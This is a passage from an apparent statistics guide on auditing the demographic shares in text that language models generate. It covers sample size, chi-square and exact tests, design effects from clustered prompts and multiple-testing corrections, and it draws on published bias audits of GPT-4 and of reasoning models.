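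An equivalence test takes a mismatch as its null hypothesis. The auditor first chooses a tolerance, ε, the smallest mismatch that would matter. The null hypothesis is that the model's true shares are at least ε away from the benchmark, so rejecting it is positive evidence of a close match. Bastian, Dette and Koletzko (2023), in *Testing equivalence of multinomial distributions*, give a version that measures distance as either the largest gap for any group or the sum of all the absolute gaps. If the observed distance is below ε, a program finds the best-fitting shares that lie exactly ε apart and simulates many samples from them. The auditor declares a match only if the observed distance is smaller than about 95% of the simulated ones. Bastian and colleagues developed the procedure for comparing two samples but note that it transfers easily to one sample and a fixed benchmark.

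A simpler, more cautious method is to calculate a 90% confidence interval for each group's gap and declare a match only if every interval lies inside the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method allows a 5% error on each side. This standard is hard to meet with small samples. If 100 stories matched the benchmark of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5% exactly, the interval for group A would extend about eight points in each direction. With a five-point tolerance, a truly representative model would need roughly 1,000 stories to have a 90% chance of passing on group A.

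The same calculation limits what Seth and colleagues could learn from their closest match. This was the set of Rajasthan birth stories generated with the "a different story" prompt, where Other Backward Classes were only two percentage points below their population share. Even if the stories had been independent, 100 of them could show only that the model's true share was within about ten points of the population's.

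Ostrovski (2026), in *New Equivalence Tests for Approximate Independence in Contingency Tables*, tests whether the variables in a two-way table are independent to within a tolerance, measured on his own scale of relative deviation. For a three-by-three table, the smallest tolerance that the better of his two methods could establish with 90% probability was 0.400 with 100 observations and 0.040 with 10,000, so a tolerance ten times tighter took a hundred times as much data. He also found that the tests could declare approximate independence too readily when a category was nearly empty, so an audit that includes very rare groups needs particular care.

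Ostrovski's examples with real data give the smallest tolerance at which each test would succeed, so readers can apply their own standard. An auditor who sets the tolerance in advance should not use the same figure for every group. A limit of five points is strict for group A, but a model could meet it while almost never writing about group D, whose share is only 5%. A limit of two points for group D would rule that out, but would require about 1,300 stories for the same 90% chance of passing.

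## How many generated texts are needed

The number of generated texts needed depends on how rare the smallest group of interest is and how small a gap the auditor wants to detect. If the sample is too small, a group's complete absence could be due to chance. If it is very large, even a gap of one percentage point can be statistically significant.

### Looking for 1% of the population

Scheduled Tribes are about 1% of the population of Uttar Pradesh, so each story by a representative model has a 99% chance of being about someone else. Seth and colleagues collected their stories in sets of 100, and the chance that a whole set omits the tribes is

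0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366.

A model that followed the population exactly would therefore omit the tribes from 36.6% of its sets. A single set of 100 cannot distinguish this model from one that never wrote about them. The non-significant result for the tribes in the state's baseline birth stories provides almost no evidence of whether GPT-4 Turbo under-represents them.

The result for Scheduled Tribes in Rajasthan's baseline birth stories was also non-significant, but it is informative because the tribes are 13% of that state's population. A representative model would leave them out of all 100 stories in only about one in a million sets. Any count below seven would have been significant, so the model must have written about them in at least seven stories.

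The probability that a 1% group never appears falls below 5% at 299 stories. For any rare group, the number of stories needed is roughly three divided by the group's share. Combining the baseline stories about births, weddings and deaths would give 300 for Uttar Pradesh, which is just enough. An auditor who wants to test for a surplus as well as a shortage usually allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, which requires 368 stories.

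Even that is enough only to detect total absence. Many more stories are needed to detect a model that writes about a group half as often as it should:

| Group's population share | Texts for an expected count of 5 | Texts for absence to have a probability below 5% | Texts for an 80% chance of detecting half the proper share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 25 | 14 | 110 |
| 10% | 50 | 29 | 240 |
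| 5% | 100 | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 500 | 299 | 2,600 |

The last column comes from a normal approximation for a test of one group against all the others at the 5% level. Like every calculation in this section, it assumes that the texts are independent draws. If they resemble one another, the auditor needs more texts.

### Where the rule of five came from

The second column of the table follows the textbook rule of at least 5 expected texts per group, which helps keep the p-value accurate. The chi-square curve is smooth, but counts are whole numbers, so the statistic can take only certain values. When there are only a few possible values, the curve describes them poorly. In *Chi-Square Test*, Howell gives the example of a two-by-two table with four observations in each row and column, where the only possible values are 0, 2 and 8.

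For the 1% group in 100 stories, a test of that group against all the others gives a chi-square statistic of 1.01 whether the group appears in no stories or in two. With three stories the statistic rises to 4.04, for a p-value of 4.4%. But a representative model would write three or more such stories in 7.9% of sets, so the test raises false alarms more often than the intended 5%, and all of them are surpluses. A missing group adds only its expected count, here 1, to the overall chi-square statistic, whereas a surplus can add much more. With small expected counts, the test can easily flag a rare group as over-represented but can't flag it as missing, even though auditors are usually looking for missing groups.

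Statisticians were already using an expected count of five as a cut-off in the 1930s, but textbooks usually trace the rule to Cochran (1952), in *The χ² Test of Goodness of Fit*. According to Howell, Cochran acknowledged that the number seemed arbitrary. His own recommendation, which Kroonenberg and Verbeek (2018) quote in *The Tale of Cochran's Rule* from his 1954 follow-up paper, was more lenient than the version most textbooks repeat. It allowed an expected count as low as 1 if relatively few expected counts, about one in five, were below 5. Cochran never explained how he arrived at this rule, but he considered the approximation good enough if a p-value of 5% from the chi-square table corresponded to a true p-value between 4% and 6%.

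Kroonenberg and Verbeek checked it by computing exact probabilities for 1.3 million tables. In tables with two rows and four or five columns, the true p-values stayed within Cochran's limits, and in three-by-three tables they were closer still. Tables with two rows and three columns often fell outside the limits, though almost all stayed between 3% and 7%. Two-by-two tables were the worst, needing a smallest expected count of about 15 to stay within even the wider limits.

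These were tests of independence with fixed row and column totals, so the numbers apply only loosely to a comparison with census shares. The pattern is still a useful warning that a minimum expected count of five is least adequate for audits that compare only two groups, such as women and men. A strict reading of Cochran's rule also doesn't allow any group in a four-group audit to have an expected count below five, because one group in four is 25%, more than the 20% he allowed.

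### Exact and simulated p-values

An exact multinomial test avoids the chi-square approximation. A program lists every possible set of counts, calculates the probability of each under the benchmark, and adds up the probabilities of those at least as far from the benchmark as the observed set. With four groups, there are 176,851 possible sets for 100 stories, which a computer can list in moments, and about 168 million for 1,000 stories.

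McDonald (2014), in *Small numbers in chi-square and G–tests*, recommends exact tests for any sample below 1,000, whatever the expected counts. His example is a study of 11 people with a torn knee ligament, nine in the right knee and two in the left. If both knees are equally at risk, each expected count is 5.5, which satisfies the rule of five. The chi-square test gives a p-value of 3.5% and the exact test gives 6.5%, so only the chi-square result is significant at the 5% level.

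Exact tests can be much stricter than their nominal level, which makes them miss more real differences. With 11 injuries, an exact test at the 5% level rejects only if at least ten are on the same side, which happens by chance 1.2% of the time. Howell describes a compromise, the mid-p value, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. Also halving the probability of the equally likely result on the other side gives a mid-p value of 3.9% for the knees. The choice rarely matters when a p-value is far from 5%, and McDonald advises readers not to worry much about it unless the expected counts are in single digits or the result is only just significant.

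When there are too many possible sets to list, simulation works nearly as well. The program draws thousands of random samples from the benchmark, each the same size as the real sample, and computes the chi-square statistic for each. The p-value is the proportion of simulated statistics at least as large as the observed one. With 10,000 simulated samples, a p-value near 5% has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points.

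Neither method makes a small sample more informative. If none of 100 stories is about a group that makes up 1% of the population, the exact p-value is 0.63. That value is accurate, but the auditor still can't tell whether the model ever writes about the group.

### Merging small groups

Merging rare groups raises the expected counts and can help the test detect a mismatch. McDonald explains that each extra group adds a degree of freedom, which raises the value the statistic must reach to be significant, while a group with few observations usually adds little to the statistic. He advises deciding which groups to merge before analyzing the data.

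After categories are merged, the test can no longer detect differences inside the merged category. If an auditor combined Scheduled Tribes with Scheduled Castes in Uttar Pradesh, the expected count for 100 stories would rise from 1 for Scheduled Tribes alone to about 21 for the merged category, which satisfies the rule of five. But a model that wrote 21 stories about Scheduled Castes and none about Scheduled Tribes would also match that expected count.

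Seth and colleagues coded each religion separately, but for the test they kept only Hinduism and Islam separate and merged all the others, because the smaller religions appeared so rarely. An auditor who must merge groups can still publish the separate counts.

### Power and the size of the mismatch

Power is the probability that a test will reject the null hypothesis when a mismatch of a given size really exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, which still means missing one real mismatch in five. To plan the sample, the auditor must put a number on the mismatch. The usual measure is the effect size w. If a group's benchmark share is p and the model's true share is q, then

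w = √(the sum over all groups of (q − p)² / p).

For n texts and four groups, the chi-square statistic averages roughly 3 + nw². It exceeds the 5% cut-off of 7.81 in 80% of samples when nw² is about 10.9, so the required number of texts is about 10.9/w².

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which groups A, B, C and D have population shares of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%. It covers a model that over-represents group A and under-represents the others in proportion to their population shares.

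| w | Group A's share of outputs | Texts needed for 80% power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 65% | 1,090 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 121 |
| 0.5 | 84% | 44 |

Halving w quadruples the number of texts needed. With 44 texts, group D would have an expected count of only 2.2, so that figure needs some caution, and the auditor should use an exact or simulated p-value.

Researchers often call these three values of w small, medium and large, but the labels are misleading for rare groups. If a model never writes about a group with 1% of the population and is otherwise representative, w is only 0.1, which counts as a small effect even though the group is missing entirely. The four-group test would need about 730 stories for an 80% chance of detecting this. (The general formula gives about 1,080 because it allows for chance variation in the missing group's count, which is in fact always zero.) A test only for a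 shortage of that group would need 299 stories. An auditor interested in a particular rare group should therefore plan a separate test for it.

Detecting a large gap takes far fewer texts. General Castes made up 70% of GPT-4 Turbo's baseline birth stories for Rajasthan, against 27% of the population. A dozen stories would have detected a gap of that size about 88% of the time. Each set had 100 stories, which was more than enough to detect this gap but far too few to tell whether a 1% group was missing.

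### When everything is significant

In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If a model makes 51% of its characters women and the benchmark is 50%, this same one-percentage-point gap has a p-value of 53% with 1,000 texts, 4.6% with 10,000, which is just under the usual 5% threshold, and less than one in a billion with 100,000.

The smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. For a benchmark of 50%, it is 9.8 percentage points with 100 texts, 3.1 with 1,000, 1.0 with 10,000 and 0.3 with 100,000. Few models will match any benchmark to within 0.3 points, so a large enough audit will almost certainly show a significant gap.

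In large samples, small errors in the benchmark also produce statistically significant gaps. The 2020 US census, for example, reported a Hispanic share of 18.7%, but the corrected figure is about 19.6%. If a model matched the corrected share, an auditor testing 10,000 characters against the published 18.7% would find a significant Hispanic surplus about 63% of the time. Collecting more texts would make this false finding more likely.

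### GPT-4's patients

Two audits of invented patients show the uses and limits of planning a sample size. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to describe patients with each of 18 conditions, as a teacher might when preparing cases for medical students. Some of the conditions, such as COVID-19, are about equally common across groups, while others are more common in some groups for biological or social reasons.

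Before collecting the cases, the researchers calculated that 1,000 per condition would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of at least seven percentage points from the real share of patients, under the most conservative assumptions. The usual formulas also give numbers below 1,000. For a group that makes up half the patients, about 400 cases are enough if the benchmark is exact, and about 800 if it is another sample of the same size. They wrote ten prompts, some asking for a full case report and others for a single line, and ran each 100 times per condition. Every prompt asked for the patient's demographic details.

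The real shares came from published US studies and official statistics. The comparison used a chi-square test of independence, which treats the benchmark as a second sample, and corrected for repeated testing. The racial mix differed significantly from the benchmark for all 18 conditions. The gender mix differed significantly for all but prostate cancer and pre-eclampsia (a complication of pregnancy), where the condition effectively determines the patient's sex.

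The differences were so large that the choice of test mattered little. Of the 1,000 patients GPT-4 generated with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 were Black and 835 were women. Both groups have a higher risk of the disease, but the model exaggerated the difference. It also made 97% of its rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of its multiple sclerosis patients women. These percentages exclude 65 and 30 cases with no stated gender, but even if all of those were men, the shares of women would be 91% and 93%. For COVID-19 and colon cancer, which affect men and women about equally, GPT-4 wrote mostly about men. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally underrepresented, except in stereotyped conditions such as tuberculosis and hepatitis B, where they were overrepresented.

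Zack and colleagues then changed the prompts. Mentioning the United States had little effect, but mentioning Canada or Norway sharply increased the number of White patients for most diseases, even though Canada is more racially diverse than the United States. Asking the model to consider how common the disease is in each group also had little effect. Asking it to avoid bias produced too many women and too many Black patients for every disease.

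A separate experiment kept the medical details of 19 cases fixed and changed only the patient's race or gender. GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging, such as a CT scan, 9% less often for Black patients than for White patients, which is closer to allocational harm than to representational harm.

### The same audit with reasoning models

In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient-generation experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They ran ten prompts 100 times for each of 18 conditions, which produced 18,000 cases per model and 36,000 in all. They used a goodness-of-fit test, again corrected for repeated testing.

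The test rejected the racial benchmark for all 18 conditions and both models, with every corrected p-value below 0.001. It also rejected the gender benchmark for every condition that affects both sexes. Such uniform results don't show which conditions are most distorted. The low p-values also don't imply large gaps, because with 1,000 cases, a gap of six or seven percentage points for a group that makes up half the patients is enough for a p-value of 0.001. An error of that size in the published disease figures could produce the same p-value.

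Docking and colleagues therefore added a second standard, counting a gap as practically important only if it exceeded 20 percentage points. At least one racial group had a gap this large in 14 of the 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 of the 18 for DeepSeek-R1. In the remaining conditions, the racial mismatch was statistically significant but no gap exceeded 20 points. Gender gaps exceeded 20 points in 10 conditions for o3-mini and 12 for DeepSeek-R1.

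Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the researchers repeated the analysis at 10 and 30 points and report that the findings were robust. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged conditions, and raising it can only remove them, so "robust" must mean that the overall conclusion held, not that the counts stayed the same.

The table gives the median gap across the 18 conditions, in percentage points, with the range in brackets.

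| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

For a typical condition, o3-mini's share of Black patients was 44 percentage points too high, a gap far too large for sampling error or a slightly wrong benchmark to explain. The models exaggerated the share of whichever gender is more common among real patients. For many of the 18 conditions that is men, so the medians for women are negative, but the models did not write too few women for every condition.

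The median gaps for Asian patients are small, but they can still reflect severe underrepresentation. If 5% of the real patients with a disease are Asian, a gap of −4.6 points means that the model almost never wrote about an Asian patient. A 20-point threshold can't flag this, because a group with a 5% share can fall short by at most five points.

### Have the newer models become worse?

Docking and colleagues compared their results with the GPT-4 figures from Zack and colleagues, using the same 20-point standard:

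| Model | Conditions flagged for race | Conditions flagged for gender | Median gap for Black patients |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | +15 |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | +44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | +31 |

They conclude that the reasoning models were no better than GPT-4. That is fair for race, but o3-mini had fewer flagged conditions than GPT-4 for gender. A difference of two conditions is weak evidence of a change in either direction, because a gap that moves from 19 points to 21 adds a condition to the count. The increase in the median gap for Black patients is stronger evidence.

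Docking and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit to the comparison. They took the GPT-4 results from the earlier paper instead of running GPT-4 again beside the newer models, and the prompts differed. The prompts for the newer models specified a US population, while the main GPT-4 prompts named no country. Docking and colleagues argue that naming the country should, if anything, have brought the newer models closer to US figures, so the comparison is conservative. But Zack and colleagues had found that mentioning the United States made little difference to GPT-4. This finding weakens that argument, though it also suggests that the change of prompt is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 points to 44. To attribute the rise to the models with confidence, researchers would have to give all three the same prompts over the same period.

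## Independence, choice of prompts and repeated testing

A goodness-of-fit test assumes that the outputs are independent, meaning that if the model's overall shares are already known, the group in one story gives no information about the group in the next. This assumption is reasonable if the auditor uses one prompt and one version of the model, and starts a fresh context for every request so that earlier outputs can't affect later ones. Each story is then a separate draw from the same distribution. A model that makes every engineer a man still produces independent draws, from a distribution with only one outcome.

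Van der Linden and colleagues generated each worker profile in its own context and used one fixed prompt template for all occupations. Keeping to one model version is harder with a commercial model, because the company can change the model behind a name without notice. An auditor can request a dated version, if the company offers one, and send the prompts in mixed order, so that a change partway through affects all of them about equally.

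### Several characters from one story

Characters in the same story tend to belong to the same group. In the earlier example of 100 wedding stories with groups A, B and C, 40 of the couples were mixed. If the partners' groups had been unrelated, about 62 couples would have been mixed. The within-story correlation, ρ, measures this tendency on a scale where 0 means the partners' groups are unrelated and 1 means they are always the same. Here it is 1 − 40/62.4 = 0.36.

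The statistician Leslie Kish turned this correlation into a correction for surveys, which Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, recommend for language models. For clusters of m outputs each, the variance of a share is larger than under independence by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For couples, m is 2 and the design effect is 1.36, so the 200 partners provide about as much information as 200/1.36 = 147 independent characters. If each story had five family members, all from the same group, the design effect would be 5 and each family would count as one character. Coding only the main character in each story avoids the problem.

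### Many stories from a few prompts

Prompts also form clusters. A request for a story about a village wedding and a request for one about a palace wedding may produce quite different castes, so two stories from the same prompt are more alike than two from different prompts. Suppose an auditor writes 10 prompts, collects 10 stories from each, and finds a within-prompt correlation of 0.3. The design effect is

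1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7,

and the 100 stories are worth about 27 independent ones. In the example with population shares of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the chi-square statistic of 19.42 falls to 19.42/3.7 = 5.25, below the 7.81 needed for significance. The p-value rises from 0.0002 to about 0.15. Group A's adjusted residual falls from 4.29 to 2.23, which is still outside ±1.96 but inside the limits of ±2.50 that allow for testing four groups.

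Collecting more stories from the same prompts hardly helps. The table keeps the correlation at 0.3.

| Prompts | Stories per prompt | Total stories | Design effect | Equivalent independent stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 3.7 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 30.7 | 33 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 100 |

The audits of GPT-4 and the reasoning models used the layout in the second row, with ten prompts run 100 times each for every disease. Even if the correlation were only 0.05, the 1,000 patients for each disease would provide only as much information as about 170 independent ones.

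A correlation of 0.3 is high. For a group with an average share of 60%, it means that the shares for individual prompts have a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. Real values vary a lot, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found for tests of language models' abilities. On one reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which implies a design effect of about 9. On another reading test, the standard error rose by only 10%.

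The prompts should count as clusters only if the claim extends beyond them to similar prompts. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of guidance from the US government's standards agency, distinguishes a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If an audit's claim is only about the average over the ten prompts the auditor wrote, the choice of prompts adds no chance error, and the ordinary standard error is, if anything, slightly too large. The design effect of 3.7 applies if the claim is that the model favors group A in wedding stories however people ask for them, which is how most readers will interpret an audit.

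*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows by simulation that ordinary confidence intervals become less trustworthy as the sample grows, because they narrow around a value that depends on choices the researcher made at the start. In Messing's applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Little of that came from the wording of prompts, which accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in his data on safety ratings. The choice of which language model did the rating mattered far more.

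Messing therefore recommends a small pilot in which the researcher varies each choice and estimates how much variance it contributes. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, uses a similar breakdown to decide whether an audit needs more repetitions, more models or both. A pilot with only one prompt can't provide this breakdown. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that repeated sampling from one prompt measures the randomness of the sampling and holds the wording fixed.

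### Adjusting the test

Dividing the chi-square statistic by a single design effect is the simplest case of a method that J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott developed for survey data in the early 1980s. In practice each group has its own design effect, because a change of prompt may shift one group's share a lot and another's very little. The first-order Rao-Scott adjustment divides the statistic by a weighted average of these design effects. If the benchmark is roughly right, a group with population share p has a weight of about 1 − p. Suppose the design effects for groups A to D are 5, 3, 2 and 1. The average is

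(0.40 × 5 + 0.80 × 3 + 0.85 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) / 3 = 2.35,

and the statistic falls from 19.42 to 8.26, for a p-value of about 4%. A second-order version also reduces the degrees of freedom when the design effects are unequal. Survey software usually compares the result with an F distribution instead of chi-square, to allow for having estimated the design effects from a limited number of clusters. With ten prompts and a common design effect, this raises the cut-off from 7.81 to about 8.9.

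Resampling avoids these formulas, provided the program redraws whole prompts with all their stories. Resampling single stories, as with the fractional counts, would break up the clusters and repeat the original error.

Neither method works well with few prompts. Didenko and colleagues cite about 50 clusters as a common minimum, and report that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. With ten prompts, a more cautious method is to calculate the group's share for each prompt and treat those ten percentages as the data. The margin of error is then 2.26 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

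### Stories written with earlier ones in view

In the Indian audit, the prompts for "another story" and "a different story" included the model's earlier stories. If each prompt included all the stories so far, the hundredth contained about 50,000 words of them, and the 100 stories form one linked sequence. The usual p-value then has no clear basis, because it assumes 100 independent draws and the auditor has observed only one sequence.

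Dependence between stories could make the ordinary test either too lenient or too cautious. Suppose each story repeats the group of the previous one with probability 0.8 and otherwise draws a group afresh. The design effect is about (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9, so 100 stories are worth roughly a dozen independent ones. But if a model responds to "a different story" by avoiding the last caste it used, the counts would vary less than under independent draws, and the test would be too cautious. The 70% share of Scheduled Tribes in Odisha's "a different story" death stories might reflect a stable response to the prompt, or the model might have written one tribal story early on and then imitated it. A second sequence could have begun differently.

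The audit contains 12 sequences for each prompt, one for every combination of state and ritual. Treating each sequence as a single observation gives a valid test of a simpler claim, that asking for variety lowers the General Caste share. For both requests, the share was lower than the baseline in all 12 sequences. If a request had no effect, and a rise and a fall were equally likely, 12 falls out of 12 would happen about once in 4,000 tries. This is good evidence that both requests lowered the share, but it does not give a precise estimate for any one state. To measure the size of the effect, an auditor could replace each sequence of 100 with 20 separate sequences of five and resample whole sequences.

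### Variation between runs

Even separate requests can vary more than independent draws should. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models the answers to 826 personality questionnaires and asked them to invent a person, including a gender, to match each one. Each model generated ten full populations from the same questionnaires. Under independent sampling, the standard deviation of a share p between populations would be at most √(p(1 − p)/826). The table compares this limit with the observed standard deviation for four of the models. The fifth, Llama 3.2 3B, produced only men.

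| Model | Average share of women | Observed standard deviation, in points | Under independent sampling, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.82% | 2.13 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.03% | 2.56 | 1.44 |
| GPT-4o | 25.71% | 1.36 | 1.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.84% | 1.09 | 1.14 |

For GPT-3.5, ten independent populations would differ this much only about once in 100,000 tries, and for Llama 3.1 70B about once in 1,000. The other two models show no more variation than expected by chance. The cause is unclear from these figures, but it could be a change in the software between runs or some link between personas generated together.

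Amidei and colleagues read the low standard deviations as a sign of consistency, which is fair for practical purposes, since two points hardly matter to a share of 91%. But GPT-3.5's variance is about 4.5 times what independent draws would produce, so one population of 826 gives only about as much information as 180 independent personas, and its margin of error is about four points instead of two. An auditor could not have detected this from a single population, but could have done so by generating the same number of personas over several days and comparing the results.

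### Profiles or occupations as the unit

The choice of unit can greatly change a p-value. For each model and group, van der Linden and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that predicts the group's share of the generated profiles from its official share in the 41 occupations. They fitted a raw version and a robust version, which gives less weight to unusual occupations, and used the robust one for their main results. The table gives the standard errors for GPT-4 of the intercept, which describes the group's share of profiles in an occupation where its official share is at the median.

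| Group | Raw regression | Robust regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 0.226 | 0.006 |
| White | 0.202 | 0.004 |
| Hispanic | 0.218 | 0.004 |
| Asian | 0.306 | 0.014 |
| Black | 0.456 | 0.031 |

For women, the two intercepts are almost the same, at −0.137 and −0.132, but the p-value is 0.545 in the raw regression and about 10⁻⁹⁹ in the robust one.

DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000 profiles per occupation and the other models wrote 10,000. If each profile counts as an independent observation, DeepSeek's standard error should be √10, or about 3.2, times as large as the others'. In the robust regressions for White workers, it is 0.012, against 0.003 or 0.004 for the other models. In the raw regressions it is 0.263, close to Mistral-medium's 0.254. This suggests that the robust regression behaves as if it had hundreds of thousands of independent observations per model, and the raw regression as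 if it had 41.

Tiny standard errors are right for a claim about the profiles' average share in these particular occupations, because 10,000 draws measure each share very precisely. But a fitted curve describes a general tendency across occupations, and for that they are too small. The occupations scatter widely around the curve, and generating 10,000 more biologist profiles would not reduce that scatter. The unit of analysis for the general claim is therefore the occupation, and the larger standard errors are closer to the truth.

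Another problem with the p-values for women is that both test whether the intercept is zero, which corresponds to 50% women, but women are only about 36% of the workers in the median occupation. Testing GPT-4's intercept against 36% with the raw standard error gives a p-value of about 5%. GPT-4's surplus of women at that point on the curve is therefore only borderline significant, although the published table gives it the highest level of significance.

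### What a single prompt can support

With fresh contexts and enough outputs, one prompt gives an accurate estimate of the model's shares for that prompt. Whether the result extends to other prompts has to be tested, and Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) ran a demanding version of that test in *Bias in Language Models*. They compared a standard test, which measured how probable male and female words were after a fragment such as "accountant is", with three realistic writing tasks: bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, personas of workers who use a product, and short texts for people learning English. All the tasks covered the same 40 occupations. For each task, they scored the models on distance from an even gender split, overall lean towards men, and agreement with stereotypes.

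The standard scores did not predict scores on the realistic tasks. Across the seven models that allowed the comparison, the rank correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. Scores on the realistic tasks did not predict each other either. Across nine models, the average correlations were 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and language exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises. A model could therefore look relatively unbiased in bedtime stories but biased in personas.

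With only seven models, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.8 to be significant, so the study can't rule out a moderate relationship. But it gives no support for using one task as a stand-in for another. Rewording a task seems to matter less. When Lum and colleagues tried ten versions of each prompt on three Llama 2 models, for example replacing "child" with "young person", scores varied less on the realistic tasks than on the standard test.

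Didenko and colleagues found more stability, though within a single format. They gave twenty models pairs of defensible choices that reflected different cultural values, and varied the topic, the role the model played, the language and the temperature. The models' ranking remained stable even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. Stable rankings would not be enough for an audit that compares output shares with a census, because that comparison depends on the scores.

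Van der Linden and colleagues acknowledge that their findings apply to the prompt they used, which required an ethnicity for every profile.

### Seventy-two comparisons

Seth and colleagues compared each set of stories with the census only once, which keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% for each set. But they drew conclusions from all 72 sets, so testing each set once does not justify skipping a correction. If every null hypothesis were true, 72 tests at the 5% level would produce 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 false positives on average. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be about 97%. The stars in their charts involve 252 tests, one for each of four caste groups in 36 sets and each of three religious groups in the other 36.

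Bonferroni's method limits the chance of even one false positive to 5%. For 72 tests, each p-value must be below 0.05/72, or about 0.0007, to count as significant. This strict threshold causes the auditor to miss some real differences.

False discovery rate control, which the persona audit used, allows some false positives but limits their expected proportion among the significant results. The usual Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the 72 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth smallest with 0.05 × k/72. The auditor finds the largest k that passes and declares the k smallest p-values significant. If only one result is strong, the threshold is 0.0007, the same as Bonferroni's. If 36 results pass, it is 0.025. The procedure suits an audit that maps many differences, but Bonferroni is better when a single false accusation would do serious harm. The basic version assumes that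 the tests are independent or positively related, which isn't true of tests on separate groups in one set, because a surplus for one group forces a shortfall elsewhere.

Neither method can fix p-values that were wrong to begin with. In the persona audit, the correction changed the p-value for women in the raw regression from 0.545 to 0.641 and left the robust one near 10⁻⁹⁹, so it had far less effect than the choice of unit. In the Indian audit, the 48 sets with earlier stories in view have no reliable p-values, so only the 24 baseline sets can be usefully corrected.

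The excess of General Castes remains significant in all 12 baseline caste sets, as expected from the adjusted residuals. The weakest case is Odisha's death stories, where the overall test still has a p-value of about two in 100 million or less. The shortage of Muslims in Uttar Pradesh also remains significant for births and weddings. In each set, 19 Muslim stories were expected and at most one was observed, so the Muslim term alone adds at least 17.1 to the chi-square statistic. With three religious categories, the p-value is 0.0002 or lower.

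Seth and colleagues' claim that the baseline significantly over-represented Hindus in every state is much weaker. If all 100 stories in a set are Hindu, the largest possible excess, the statistic is 100 × (1 − p)/p, where p is the Hindu share of the population. The results for the other three states are as follows:

| State | Hindu share of population | Statistic if every story is Hindu | P-value |
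| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil Nadu | 87% | 14.9 | 0.0006 |
| Rajasthan | 88% | 13.6 | 0.0011 |
| Odisha | 94% | 6.4 | 0.041 |

An all-Hindu set of stories from Tamil Nadu would just meet Bonferroni's threshold, but one from Rajasthan would not. Both would be significant under false discovery rate control, because the 12 caste results alone raise the cut-off to almost 1%. An all-Hindu set from Odisha would be significant under that method only if at least 60 of the 72 p-values were about 4% or lower. An exact test for a Hindu surplus alone gives Odisha a p-value of 0.2%, which is still above Bonferroni's threshold. The real sets were also slightly smaller than 100, because the researchers left out stories whose religion was unclear.

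Some smaller caste differences are not statistically significant even before any correction. In Odisha's baseline death stories, Scheduled Castes were six percentage points above their population share and Scheduled Tribes six percentage points below theirs. The adjusted residuals are 1.6 and −1.4, so independent draws from a representative model could easily have produced either gap.

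## Percentage-point gaps and other measures of size

The chi-square test rejected the benchmark shares for the 100 stories about groups A, B, C and D, but it didn't measure how far the stories' shares were from the benchmark. The percentage-point gap and the representation ratio, which is a group's share of the stories divided by its benchmark share, both measure this.

| Group | Benchmark | Stories | Gap, in points | Ratio |
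| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 81% | +21 | 1.35 |
| B | 20% | 8% | −12 | 0.40 |
| C | 15% | 10% | −5 | 0.67 |
| D | 5% | 1% | −4 | 0.20 |

Group D has the smallest percentage-point gap but the greatest proportional loss. Its share of the stories is four percentage points below its population share, a shortfall of 80 percent. Calling the group "4% underrepresented" in a headline would confuse percentage points with percent and make its near-disappearance seem trivial.

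A group's shortfall can't exceed its population share. Group D can fall short by at most five points and group A by 60, so ranking deficits by gap tends to put large groups first. Ratios have a ceiling that is lower for larger groups. Group A's ratio can't exceed 1.67, which it would reach if every story were about group A, while group D's could reach 20. A group with half its population share has a ratio of 0.5 and a group with double its share has a ratio of 2, so charts of ratios should use a logarithmic scale, which places both equally far from 1.

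### One surplus, several deficits

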